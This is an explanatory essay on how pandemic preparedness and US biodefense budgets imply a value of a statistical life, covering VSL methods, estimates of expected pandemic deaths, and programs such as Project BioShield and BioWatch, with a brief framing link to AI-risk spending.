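# What pandemic preparedness budgets before and after COVID-19 imply about the value governments place on preventing mass deaths, and what follows for AI risk

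## How a budget can show what a government pays to prevent deaths

Pandemic preparedness is the work governments do before an outbreak to limit deaths from it, such as stockpiling drugs and masks, funding vaccine research and monitoring for new diseases. Governments pay for this every year, though the next pandemic may not come for decades. Spending to reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence likewise has yearly costs and a benefit that may be decades away. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider both risks along with nuclear war, and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more US spending on all three.

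When US agencies write safety rules, they usually value each death prevented at more than $10 million. Pandemic budgets contain no such figure. Congress votes a sum for vaccines or surveillance, and the value it places on a life has to be inferred from that sum. Economists call this revealed willingness to pay, meaning a value inferred from what someone spends or refuses to spend rather than from what they say. Setting aside for now the doubt that budgets express preferences at all, how close the implied value comes to $10 million depends heavily on which spending is divided by which number of deaths.

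### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million figure is a value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total a group would pay for small reductions in risk that together save one life on average. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $50 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one death on average, so their VSL is $5 million, though none of them has put a price on a certain death, whether their own or someone else's.

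*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life* (Banzhaf 2014) recounts how the economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term "value of statistical life" in 1968. Schelling hoped that talking about risks would avoid the moral trouble of pricing lives. At the time, the usual way to value a life was to count the earnings the person would have had if they had not died. Acton, in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs*, points out that this method implies society should spend nothing to extend the lives of fatally ill children, because they have no future earnings to lose.

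There are two main ways to estimate a VSL. Wage studies measure how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs than for otherwise similar safe ones. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year for $1,420 more in annual pay, their VSL is $1,420 times 10,000, or $14.2 million. In surveys, researchers ask people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. US agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European ones tend to rely on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley. Wage studies have the advantage of using real payments, but dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways, and so do the people who take them.

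The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department has kept its 2013 method and adjusts the result for prices and real incomes, so the increase doesn't reflect new evidence about how people trade money against risk. The Department of Health and Human Services adjusts a set of estimates in 2013 dollars in much the same way. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for 2026, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million.

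That range is wide, and the evidence behind it is old. The Environmental Protection Agency concedes that the studies behind its own VSL, which EPA (2024) lists in its guidelines for economic analysis, may reflect outdated preferences about risk and income. The agency has since stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of cutting air pollution. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from Resources for the Future, criticizes that decision as a break with decades of expert guidance. So US agencies normally value a life at more than $10 million, with at least one large current exception.

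A VSL also comes from individuals' decisions about small risks to themselves. Finkel and Johnson, who surveyed laypeople about the costs and benefits of regulation, object that regulators then apply it to a very different decision, in which a society pools tens of millions of dollars or more to avert hundreds or thousands of deaths. A government's revealed willingness to pay reflects this kind of collective choice, so it may not match the VSL even if everyone involved is sensible.

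### Deaths faced and deaths averted

Calculating spending per life requires a count of lives, and for a pandemic that may never happen, that count has to be based on expected deaths. Expected deaths are the sum of the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. A 1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills a million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, although no actual year would have 10,000. Rare outcomes can account for most of the total. Adding a 0.1% annual chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million triples it to 30,000.

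Suppose a program costs $1 billion a year and averts 500 of the 10,000 deaths expected each year from a threat. It spends $100,000 per expected death faced ($1 billion divided by 10,000) and $2 million per expected death averted ($1 billion divided by 500).

Only the $2 million is a price for saving a life, so only that figure should be compared with a VSL. Someone who used the $100,000 instead would wrongly conclude that the government values its citizens at less than 1% of what the Department of Transportation does. The mistake is easy to make because the $100,000 is much easier to calculate. It requires only a budget and an estimate of the risk, while the $2 million also requires an estimate of how well the program works.

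Spending per expected death faced is still useful for comparing how much money goes to different threats, but it doesn't show why the amounts differ. A government that has no way to reduce a hazard may spend nothing on it, even if it values the lives at stake as highly as any other government does.

### What a funded or rejected project implies

Decisions about individual projects are more informative than budget totals. Suppose lawmakers know that a project costs C dollars and will avert D deaths, and suppose they fund the projects whose benefits they judge to be greater than the costs. If they fund this one, they must value each death averted at C/D or more, which gives a lower bound on their willingness to pay. If they reject it, C/D is an upper bound.

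The method is older than the term VSL. Banzhaf describes how Jack Carlson, in a 1963 dissertation supervised by Schelling, applied it to an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber. The Air Force initially estimated that designing the capsule would cost $80 million. Carlson allowed for overruns and upkeep, and assumed that the capsule would save one to three lives a year. He concluded that the minimum value the Air Force placed on a pilot's life was between $1.17 million and $9 million, depending on the assumptions. This is a minimum because the Air Force might have been willing to pay much more for the capsule.

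When a government accepts extra deaths in exchange for something else, its choice sets an upper bound, rather than a lower bound, on the value it places on a life. In 1987 Congress let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and 40 states did so. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, studied 21 of them and estimated that drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. A state that raised its limit must have valued a life at less than the time its drivers saved.

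To infer a value from the states' choices, the same economists had to assume that lawmakers knew the tradeoff and that their decisions reflected the preferences of a voter near the middle. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) defend both assumptions in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, and the defense is decent for speed limits. A widely circulated National Research Council report had set out the effects on fatalities, and none of the states later reversed its decision. But lawmakers voting on a vaccine stockpile can't consult fatality statistics for a pandemic that hasn't happened.

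The paper also gives a reason to suspect that published VSLs are too high. It treats each of the 21 states as a separate study. The average of all 21 estimates was $1.14 million per death. Keeping only the three statistically significant estimates, as a journal might, raised the average to $2.31 million.

Consistency is a harder assumption to defend than knowledge. According to Acton, it requires that halving a risk reduction halves its value and that the cause of death makes no difference. Real decisions don't fit this pattern. Gillette and Hopkins (1988), in *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life*, cite a 1980 rule on space heaters that cost $70,000 per life saved and a 1979 ban on the hormone DES in cattle feed that cost $132 million. As lower bounds, these figures don't strictly contradict each other, since a government that values a life at $132 million would also spend $70,000 to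 save one. But such a government would also have to fund every lifesaving project with a cost per life in between, and it plainly didn't. Gillette and Hopkins also report a study of rules on cancer-causing substances, in which agencies tended to regulate vigorously when saving a life cost less than $2 million and not when it cost significantly more, so there may be a rough threshold within a single field. Acton attributes the wider variation partly to real differences, such as people's greater dread of plane crashes than of car crashes, and largely to scattered decision-making, special interests and ignorance.

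### Why the average over a budget sets no bound

Suppose the $1 billion program has two parts. A drug stockpile costs $200 million and averts 400 deaths a year, at $500,000 each. A surveillance network costs $800 million and averts 100 deaths a year, at $8 million each. Suppose also that the same lawmakers rejected a laboratory that would have cost $300 million and averted 20 deaths, at $15 million each. If they are informed and consistent, the most they are willing to pay per death averted is between $8 million and $15 million.

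The average over the whole budget is still $2 million, a quarter of the minimum lawmakers have shown they will pay. It would be a weak lower bound only if they had voted to accept or reject the entire budget as a single package, intended solely to prevent these deaths. Instead, they start from last year's amount and argue over additions and cuts. The average isn't an upper bound either, because it contains no information about what they refused to fund.

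### The break-even number

Often nobody has a credible estimate of how many deaths a program averts. We can still calculate how many it would have to avert each year to break even, by dividing its annual cost by the VSL. For the $1 billion program and a VSL of $14.2 million, the break-even number is about 70 deaths a year, or 0.7% of the 10,000 expected. It is about 150 with the health department's low VSL and about 47 with the high one.

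Sunstein (2024) recommends this kind of analysis to agencies when they can't quantify a rule's benefits. He says it works best when they can at least set a lower or upper limit on those benefits, or can borrow a value from a comparable case, most obviously the VSL. For example, an analyst who doesn't know whether the program averts 200 deaths or 2,000 can still be fairly confident that it averts more than 70.

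The same calculation can use a change in probability instead of a number of deaths. Shulman and Thornley use an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, counting both economic losses and deaths. Cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth 0.2% of $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. They think the measures they recommend would cost less than that and achieve more.

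A program that clears its break-even number is worth having at the VSL the analyst chose. This result concerns what the government ought to pay, given what its citizens seem to want. Estimating what the government is willing to pay requires the bounds from its actual decisions.

### Costs that serve several purposes

All of these calculations assume that the cost of preventing pandemic deaths is known, but often it isn't, because the same spending also buys other benefits. A laboratory that can identify a new virus is used mostly to identify ordinary ones. Flu vaccine research helps with seasonal flu every winter, even if no pandemic comes. Carlson suspected that even with the bomber capsule, the Air Force was partly paying for morale, since the capsule showed crews that their commanders valued them.

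If the $1 billion program also produces $600 million a year in benefits against ordinary disease, preventing pandemic deaths has to justify only the remaining $400 million. The break-even number then drops from 70 to 28, spending per expected death averted from $2 million to $800,000, and spending per expected death faced from $100,000 to $40,000. The lower bounds fall too. If $500 million of the surveillance network's $800 million cost bought lawmakers something else they wanted, funding the network shows that they would pay at least $3 million per death averted, rather than at least $8 million.

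There is no neutral way to divide spending that serves both pandemic preparedness and other purposes. Counting all of it as pandemic spending overstates what the government paid to prevent pandemic deaths. Counting only what the government spent because of pandemic risk is better in principle, but requires knowing what it would have spent without that risk. Budget documents rarely show which division is right, and an analyst who wants a high or low figure can usually find a defensible way to produce it.

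### Whose deaths count

VSL rises with income, because people with more money can pay more to reduce a risk. The usual measure of this relationship is the income elasticity, the percentage change in VSL that goes with a 1% change in income. Kearsley assumes an elasticity of 1.0 when projecting the US figure into future years, so VSL grows at the same rate as earnings. The link to income causes little trouble within the US, since agencies apply one average VSL to everybody.

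Adjusting the value of a statistical life (VSL) for income is a problem when a threat kills worldwide. With an income elasticity of 1.0 across borders, a country with a tenth of US income has a VSL of $1.42 million. Saving 500 people through the $1 billion program is then worth $7.1 billion if they live in the United States, so the program passes easily, but only $710 million if they live in the poorer country, so it fails. Some published estimates of the elasticity are nearer 0.5, which would raise the poorer country's VSL to about $4.5 million and let the program pass. An analyst can avoid the problem by using one VSL for everyone, but that is an ethical decision that can't be derived from wage studies.

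Governments mostly count only deaths at home when they set budgets, as Shulman and Thornley do in their main calculation. Including deaths abroad also changes the figure for spending per expected death from a threat. About one in twenty-five of the world's people is American, so if a threat would kill the same share of every population, a US budget of $100,000 per expected American death is only $4,000 per expected death worldwide.

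## Expected deaths from pandemics

Most years have no pandemic, so recent death statistics are a poor guide to how many deaths to expect per year. Researchers instead estimate this number from the frequency and size of past pandemics, from curves fitted to them, or from computer simulations. The two published estimates that matter most for judging budgets are about 720,000 deaths a year worldwide from pandemic influenza alone and about 2.5 million from influenza and coronaviruses together.

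### Getting a yearly average from rare events

The simplest way to estimate expected deaths per year is to add up the deaths over a long period and divide by the number of years. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018) lists seven influenza pandemics between 1700 and 2000 with usable death tolls. Six of them each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, and the 1918 pandemic killed between 1.1% and 2.7%. Averaged over 300 years and applied to the world population of 2015, these shares give between 350,000 and 750,000 deaths a year. Without the 1918 pandemic, the average is less than 100,000.

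An average that depends this heavily on one event is unreliable, so researchers also estimate the chances of pandemics that haven't happened. They often use an exceedance curve, which gives the annual probability that deaths will exceed a given number. The area under the curve equals expected deaths per year. In the earlier example, a pandemic that kills a million people has a 1% annual chance, and one that kills 20 million has a 0.1% chance. The chance of at least a million deaths is therefore 1.1%, so the first million contribute 11,000 expected deaths. The chance of 20 million deaths is 0.1%, so the other 19 million contribute 19,000. The total is 30,000, the same as before.

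The third method is simulation. Modelers generate many hypothetical epidemics, assign each to a simulated year, and average the deaths over all the years. The list of epidemics, called an event catalog, also yields an exceedance curve, which shows the probability that deaths in a year will exceed any given number.

### Influenza alone

Fan and colleagues call an influenza pandemic moderate if it kills less than 0.1% of the world's population and severe if it kills more. Based on recent history, they estimate that two moderate pandemics occur per century, each killing 0.025% of the world's population on average, which comes to about 37,000 deaths a year.

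The 1918 pandemic is the only severe one in recent history, so they fitted an exceedance curve to published US results from AIR Worldwide, which models catastrophes for insurers. The curve puts the annual probability of a pandemic that kills at least s of every 10,000 Americans at (1 + 5.4s)^(−4/3). AIR's model estimates that a repeat of 1918 would kill 8.8 of every 10,000 Americans today, and the curve implies about a 1 in 175 chance each year of a pandemic at least that severe.

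They then scaled the US result up to the world. In AIR's model, the poorest countries lose ten times the share of their population that rich countries do. The result is a 1.6% annual chance of a severe pandemic, which would kill 0.58% of the world's population on average. That works out to 680,000 expected deaths a year. Moderate pandemics bring the total to about 720,000, and they judge that the true figure could be anywhere from 430,000 to 1 million.

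The calculation seems to leave out some deaths. It estimates the contribution of severe pandemics from the area under the US curve beyond s = 4, which includes only the deaths above 4 per 10,000 and omits the first 4 per 10,000 in every severe pandemic. Including them would raise the severe total by about a third and the overall total to roughly 950,000, which is still within the paper's range.

Fan and colleagues put the annual losses at about $500 billion, or 0.6% of global income. They use a value of a statistical life that rises with income, from about $55,000 in low-income countries to $6.6 million in high-income ones, before adjusting for age. As a result, high-income countries have 4% of the expected deaths but 37% of the dollar value of those deaths. It's slightly unclear whether the total includes lost income. The journal article counts it within the $500 billion, while their longer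 book chapter attributes $490 billion to deaths alone and estimates lost income separately, at about $80 billion.

### Influenza and coronaviruses

The larger estimate comes from *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023), a working paper that became a World Bank book chapter in 2025. Most of its authors have worked at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In their model, a virus passes from animals to people somewhere in the world, with a contagiousness and fatality rate drawn at random from plausible ranges. It spreads along travel routes while governments respond and, after a delay, vaccines arrive. They simulated the next year 100,000 times.

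In about 90% of those years, fewer than 1,500 people die. The average across all the years is 2.5 million deaths, of which influenza contributes 1.6 million and coronaviruses 890,000. Events that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4% of the catalog and 68% of the deaths, according to Madhav and colleagues. Events that kill more than 200 million make up 0.14% of the catalog and 18% of the deaths.

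Madhav and colleagues also estimate a 2 to 3% annual chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19, or roughly a 50% chance over 25 years. For COVID-19's toll, they use the 6.5 million deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2022, and they compare it with a version of the catalog adjusted to exclude unreported deaths. But the virus directly killed perhaps 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021 alone. In the full catalog, which includes unreported deaths, a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people has an annual chance of 4.2%. The model's annual chance of a pandemic that kills as many people as COVID-19 actually did is therefore closer to 4%.

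### Why the two estimates differ

Coronaviruses account for about half of the gap between 720,000 and 2.5 million. The rest comes from influenza, for which one estimate is more than double the other.

Most of the overall gap comes from the estimated frequency of severe pandemics. Fan and colleagues put the annual chance of a pandemic that kills at least 0.1% of the world's population at 1.6%, while Madhav and colleagues put it at 4.5%. Their average tolls for such a pandemic are similar, at 0.58% of the world's population for Fan and colleagues and about 0.7% for Madhav and colleagues. Madhav and colleagues' newer model also covers a slightly larger population and corrects for unrecorded deaths.

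The two estimates are not fully independent, because Jamison co-wrote both and the AIR results behind the lower figure come partly from earlier work by Madhav. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that, in 2018, a different model by Madhav and others implied substantially fewer influenza deaths than 720,000. The influenza estimate from this group of modelers has therefore more than doubled since then.

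Outsiders can't fully check why, because much of the data and code is proprietary. Rozell (2019), in *A Critique of Pandemic Catastrophe Modeling*, makes the same complaint about the insurance models and doubts that any of them can support ordinary quantitative decisions. A pandemic's size, unlike an earthquake's magnitude, depends on what people do after it starts, which is hard to predict. One forecast during the 2014 Ebola epidemic predicted that between 9,400 and 47,000 people in Liberia would catch the disease within ten weeks, but fewer than 7,000 did. Rozell also objects that modelers call a model validated when it reproduces past outbreaks, which is much easier than predicting new ones.

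This is a good reason to doubt that the estimate of 2.5 million is accurate to two significant figures, and probably even to one. It's a weaker reason to ignore the estimate, because anyone who sets a preparedness budget has to make some assumption about the risk.

### How much depends on the tail

The historical record provides a partial check. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, stopping there because vaccines and drugs later changed how epidemics ended. It measures an epidemic's intensity as the share of the world's population killed per year. On this measure, it estimates that something like COVID-19 occurs about once every 59 years, a 1.7% annual chance, which is not far from the simulated 2 to 3%. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza is expected about once every 400 years. These are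 the figures as first published; the journal issued a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in 2023.

The same data suggest a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an epidemic falls only slowly as its size increases. In the curve that Marani and colleagues fitted, the probability of exceeding a given intensity is inversely proportional to that intensity raised to the power 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Each tenfold range of sizes therefore contributes about twice as many expected deaths as the range below it, and the total is limited only by the number of people alive. The curve that Fan and colleagues used has an exponent of 4/3, which makes a pandemic ten times as large about 21 times as rare, so each range contributes roughly half as many expected deaths as the one below.

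In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extrapolated from a heavy-tailed distribution and estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur at least once every 12,000 years on average. Taken literally, this estimate adds more than 330,000 expected deaths a year from an event that has never happened.

Data on pandemics of a size people have already seen can't show which tail is right. Fan and colleagues compared their curve with a thinner-tailed one that had the same expected deaths from severe pandemics. The two curves give similar frequencies for a repeat of 1918, once in 175 years and once in 150 years. But for a pandemic that kills 0.3% of Americans and perhaps 100 million people worldwide, their curve gives once in 875 years, while the thinner-tailed curve gives once in 27 million years.

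A longer record doesn't solve the problem either. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC and found a tail so heavy that the average death toll would be infinite if the human population were unlimited. When they allowed for epidemics deadlier than any on record, up to the death of the whole population, their average rose from 4.9 million to 7 million deaths per epidemic. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the same data and showed that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, fits just as well. Corral also notes that the list is patchy, with only one epidemic, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485.

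Estimates are most sensitive for the most extreme pandemics. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) fitted power laws to the worst years in Marani and colleagues' data. The implied annual probability of extinction ranged from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 10^34, depending on how many of those years were included in the fit. That range is too wide to be useful for budgeting. Estimates of expected deaths vary much less, but the choice of tail could still easily change them by a factor of two or more.

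### Evidence of a long-run decline

Estimates based on centuries of history may be too high if epidemics have become less deadly. Grilo found that the share of the world's population dying in epidemics fell by about 1% a year between 1500 and 2023, halving roughly every 65 years, though the trend is noisy. At the average epidemic death rate since 1500, today's population would lose about 19 million people a year, compared with 2.28 million at the average rate since 1900.

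The size of this decline is doubtful. Grilo assumed that records capture only 10% of epidemic deaths in 1700 and 90% in 1900, using percentages from an analysis of war deaths. This assumption multiplies the early death tolls by ten or more. The worst years were also in the 16th century, when diseases from Europe reached the Americas. Jeff Kaufman, commenting on Grilo's analysis, observed that no population today is similarly isolated from the world's diseases, so part of the decline reflects the end of a catastrophe that could not happen again.

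Other evidence also points to a decline, though it comes from the same dataset. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza had a recurrence time of 91 years around 1918, compared with 400 years now. But they also warn that new diseases are emerging from animals more often, and that tripling this rate would cut the recurrence time to 127 years. Both trends could be real, with more outbreaks starting but better medicine making each one less deadly.

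The decline is a strong argument against applying 16th-century death rates to the present. It is a much weaker argument against the figures of 720,000 and 2.5 million, because the models behind both are meant to account for modern health care and vaccines.

### Expected deaths in the United States

About 4.2% of the world's people live in the United States. Applying that share to the two global estimates gives roughly 30,000 and 105,000 expected US deaths a year, which can serve as low and high figures to compare with US budgets. Both figures assume that Americans die in pandemics at the same rate as everyone else, which neither group of modelers believes.

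| | Fan and colleagues | Madhav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Pandemic influenza | Influenza and coronaviruses |
| Expected deaths a year, world | 720,000 | 2.5 million |
| US deaths by population share | 30,000 | 105,000 |
| US deaths at the modelers' own rates | About 7,000 | 71,000 |

The 7,000 figure comes from applying the lower estimate's death rate for all high-income countries to the US population. It's probably too low, because it depends on rich countries being far better protected than poor ones, and COVID-19 didn't follow that pattern. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 28 excess deaths per 10,000 people, compared with 19 worldwide, according to World Health Organization estimates cited by Madhav and colleagues. The 71,000 figure is harder to dismiss, since it comes directly from the simulations. If it's right, 105,000 is about 50% too high.

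The choice of estimate affects any spending comparison. A budget of $1 billion a year is about $33,000 per expected death if the United States expects 30,000 deaths, and about $143,000 if it expects 7,000. Plausible values also fall outside this range. Both estimates leave out bacteria, insect-borne diseases, unknown viruses, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, including attacks with agents such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person.

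### Engineered pandemics

Someone could also create and release a pathogen deadlier than any natural one. Estimates of this risk rely on people's judgment because no deliberately engineered pathogen has ever caused a pandemic, so researchers have no data to fit a curve to.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave a median probability of 0.01% that an engineered pathogen will cause human extinction by 2100. The median among experts in the field was about 1%. Grilo converts these to annual probabilities of 0.000128% and 0.0129%. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 10,000 or 1 million expected deaths a year, of which about 430 or 43,000 would be in the US.

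These figures cover only extinction, so they exclude an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people. Total expected deaths from engineered pandemics must therefore be higher on either group's view. Even so, adding the experts' median to the high US figure of 105,000 would raise it by about 40%, while adding the superforecasters' median would raise it by less than half a percent.

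## US biodefense spending after 2001

In the weeks after the September 11 attacks, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to US news organizations and Senate offices. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five died (Shaw 2026, *25 Years After 9/11*). Within a year, the federal government nearly quadrupled its spending on biodefense (protection against deliberate biological attacks), and it has funded biodefense ever since.

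The estimates of expected pandemic deaths leave out deliberate attacks, so they can't show whether this spending was reasonable. That depends on how often people will attack with biological weapons and how many people the attacks will kill, and the evidence on both is poor. But we can still calculate a break-even number.

### How much the government spent

Neither Congress nor the White House budget office keeps an official total of biodefense spending, so outside analysts add up budget lines from about ten agencies. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, did this in *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson 2013) leaves out programs that protect only soldiers, which is the main reason its totals are $700 million to $900 million lower than the Center's in the years for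 which both give annual figures.

| Fiscal year | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation ($ billions) | Sell and Watson ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | |
| 2002 | 5.0 | |
| 2003 | 5.6 | |
| 2004 | 7.2 | |
| 2005 | 9.5 | |
| 2006 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 2008 | | 5.5 |
| 2009 | | 8.2 |
| 2010 | | 5.7 |
| 2011 | | 5.7 |
| 2012 | | 5.6 |
| 2013 | | 5.9 |
| 2014 (request) | | 6.7 |

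The 2005 peak is partly an accounting artifact, because that year's total includes $2.5 billion for Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines over several years. Without BioShield, the total is $7.0 billion, which is still the highest in the center's series. BioShield also explains the jump in 2009. Sell and Watson's total otherwise stayed between about $5.5 billion and $6 billion from 2006 to 2013.

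Research, including new high-security laboratories, made up more than 40% of the center's total for 2001 to 2008. Less than 2% went to stopping states and terrorists from developing or acquiring biological weapons.

Figures for later years use different categories. In *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, Watson and Watson (2017) estimate that the government budgeted $12.9 billion for all health security in fiscal 2017, including defenses against nuclear and chemical threats. About 13% of this, $1.7 billion, was for programs against bioterrorism. More than half of the $12.9 billion was for programs that covered several threats at once, so the $1.7 billion figure doesn't necessarily mean biodefense spending had fallen.

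### The 2014 request

The $6.69 billion for fiscal 2014 is the president's request, not the amount Congress enacted. Most of the increase over 2013 was for building a laboratory to study animal diseases, including some that can infect people.

Only $835 million of the request, or 12%, was for programs solely for biodefense. The other $5.86 billion was for programs that also had other goals, and biodefense was secondary in some of them. The largest of these was $1.33 billion for research at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which develops defenses against bioterrorism but also studies how infections work in general. Another $658 million was to help states and cities prepare for health emergencies.

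The $835 million consisted of $331 million for the Defense Department, mostly to secure dangerous pathogens and support laboratories abroad; $255 million for the Department of Health and Human Services, almost all for BioShield; and $250 million for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

This figure is probably lower than what the government spends solely to prepare for an attack. In 2008, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) bought $405 million of anthrax vaccine with its own funds. Sell and Watson include none of that money in their total for biodefense alone. They count the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medicines, as serving several purposes, although some of its contents are useful only against an attack.

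### Project BioShield

Drug companies have little reason to develop a new smallpox vaccine, because smallpox no longer exists in nature and almost nobody would buy one. Congress tried to fix this in 2004 with the Project BioShield Act, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medical countermeasures, meaning drugs, vaccines and other medical products for use in an emergency. Elbe (2014) explains in *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* that the fund was meant to make the government's promise to buy credible enough to attract companies. Annual budgets are less convincing, because a company could spend years developing a vaccine and then find that Congress would no longer pay for it.

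Sell and Watson list the main purchases through 2012:

| Product | Quantity | Cost | Cost per dose or course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax vaccine | 28.75 million doses | $691 million | $24 |
| Anthrax antitoxins | About 75,000 courses | $470 million | $6,300 |
| Smallpox vaccine | 20 million doses | $505 million | $25 |
| Smallpox antiviral drug | 1.7 million doses | $433 million | $255 |
| Botulism antitoxin | 200,000 doses | $415 million | $2,075 |

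The table excludes the CDC's anthrax vaccine and the smallpox vaccine that the government bought before BioShield existed.

The government canceled BioShield's largest contract, an $879 million order for a new kind of anthrax vaccine, and $877 million went back into the fund. The fund's $5.6 billion was also a weaker guarantee to companies than it appeared, because about $2 billion of it went to other programs, mostly to BARDA, the federal agency that pays for late-stage development of medical countermeasures.

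Congress later authorized another $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014). But an authorization only permits spending, and the president requested $250 million for the first year. The fund now depended on annual budgets, which BioShield's founders had wanted to avoid. In *Budgeting for Medical Countermeasures*, the Bipartisan Policy Center notes that this change raised doubts about whether the program could last. It also reports that after 13 years BioShield had delivered 27 countermeasures, six of them approved by the Food and Drug Administration.

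Each purchase implies that officials valued a life at or above some minimum, which depends on how likely they thought an attack was. Suppose the $505 million smallpox vaccine would save 100,000 lives if someone released the virus. If officials saw a 1% chance of a release before the vaccine expired, they expected to save 1,000 lives at about $500,000 each. If they saw a 1-in-10,000 chance, they expected to save ten lives at about $50 million each. Either belief could explain the purchase, but only the second would show that they valued a life at more than the usual $10 million or so.

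### BioWatch

BioWatch is a network of air samplers that DHS has run since 2003 to give early warning of an attack with airborne pathogens. It had about 600 samplers in 30 cities when the infectious disease news service CIDRAP described it in *BioWatch program faces GAO, congressional scrutiny*. Workers collect the filters by hand each day and take them to a laboratory, which can identify a pathogen 12 to 36 hours after its release. The network cost between $78 million and $115 million a year from 2007 to 2013.

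The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in *Biosurveillance* (2015) that after more than a decade of operating BioWatch, DHS still didn't know how well it worked. DHS officials told the auditors that the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. But they had never specified how sensitive it needed to be to do that, and they hadn't combined their test results with their computer models to check the claim. DHS couldn't test the system fully, because that would mean releasing live anthrax over a city, so it relied on tests in sealed chambers and tests with harmless substitutes.

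The samplers also raised false alarms because they couldn't reliably distinguish dangerous pathogens from harmless relatives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015), which put the network's total cost at $1 billion.

DHS tried several times to replace or improve the system. The most ambitious attempt, Generation 3, would have tested the air automatically and produced results in under six hours. In a 2012 audit, GAO reported that Generation 3 would cost $5.8 billion through 2028. GAO also found that DHS had decided to buy the technology before defining its purpose (Los Angeles Times, 2012). DHS canceled Generation 3 in 2014 because the advantages didn't justify the cost.

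The cancellation doesn't set an upper bound on what DHS would pay to save a life, because officials didn't know how many lives Generation 3 would save. GAO pointed out that the benefit of faster detection depends on how quickly people respond, which is largely outside DHS's control.

DHS ended another upgrade in 2018, and GAO eventually closed its main 2015 recommendation as not implemented. GAO warned in *Biodefense* that the sensors in the next planned replacement could mistake pollen, soil or diesel exhaust for a pathogen. DHS put that project on hold, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

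BioWatch was still offering $10 million in grants in spring 2026 (DHS, *Homeland Security BioWatch Program*, 2026). By then Congress had broken up the office that ran it and spread the staff and funding across DHS (Coyle, *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, 2026).

BioWatch may have had some unplanned benefits. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, Seattle officials claim that the program's local committee was the first group to detect COVID-19 in the United States, because it was the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly. Even if the claim is right, those leaders could have met regularly without BioWatch's air samplers.

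At a VSL of $10 million, BioWatch would only need to prevent about nine deaths a year to justify its 2015 budget of $87 million. If an attack that would otherwise kill 10,000 people happened once a century, BioWatch would have to save about 9% of them. Early antibiotics might well save that many people after an anthrax attack, but only if the samplers detected it, and the audits found no good evidence that they would.

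### How likely a large attack is

In 2006 DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 pathogens by the danger they posed. Dozens of weapons experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as choosing a pathogen, obtaining it and selecting a target. Analysts multiplied these probabilities and used disease models to estimate the consequences. DHS classified the document as secret and later released only portions of it. The department does not appear to have published an overall probability of attack.

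At DHS's request, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the method. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. Five members of the review committee summarized the criticism in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Their main objection was that DHS treated attacks as random events with fixed probabilities, like earthquakes, even though terrorists choose whatever attack best suits their aims. The committee concluded that DHS shouldn't base future assessments on this one. DHS replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations.

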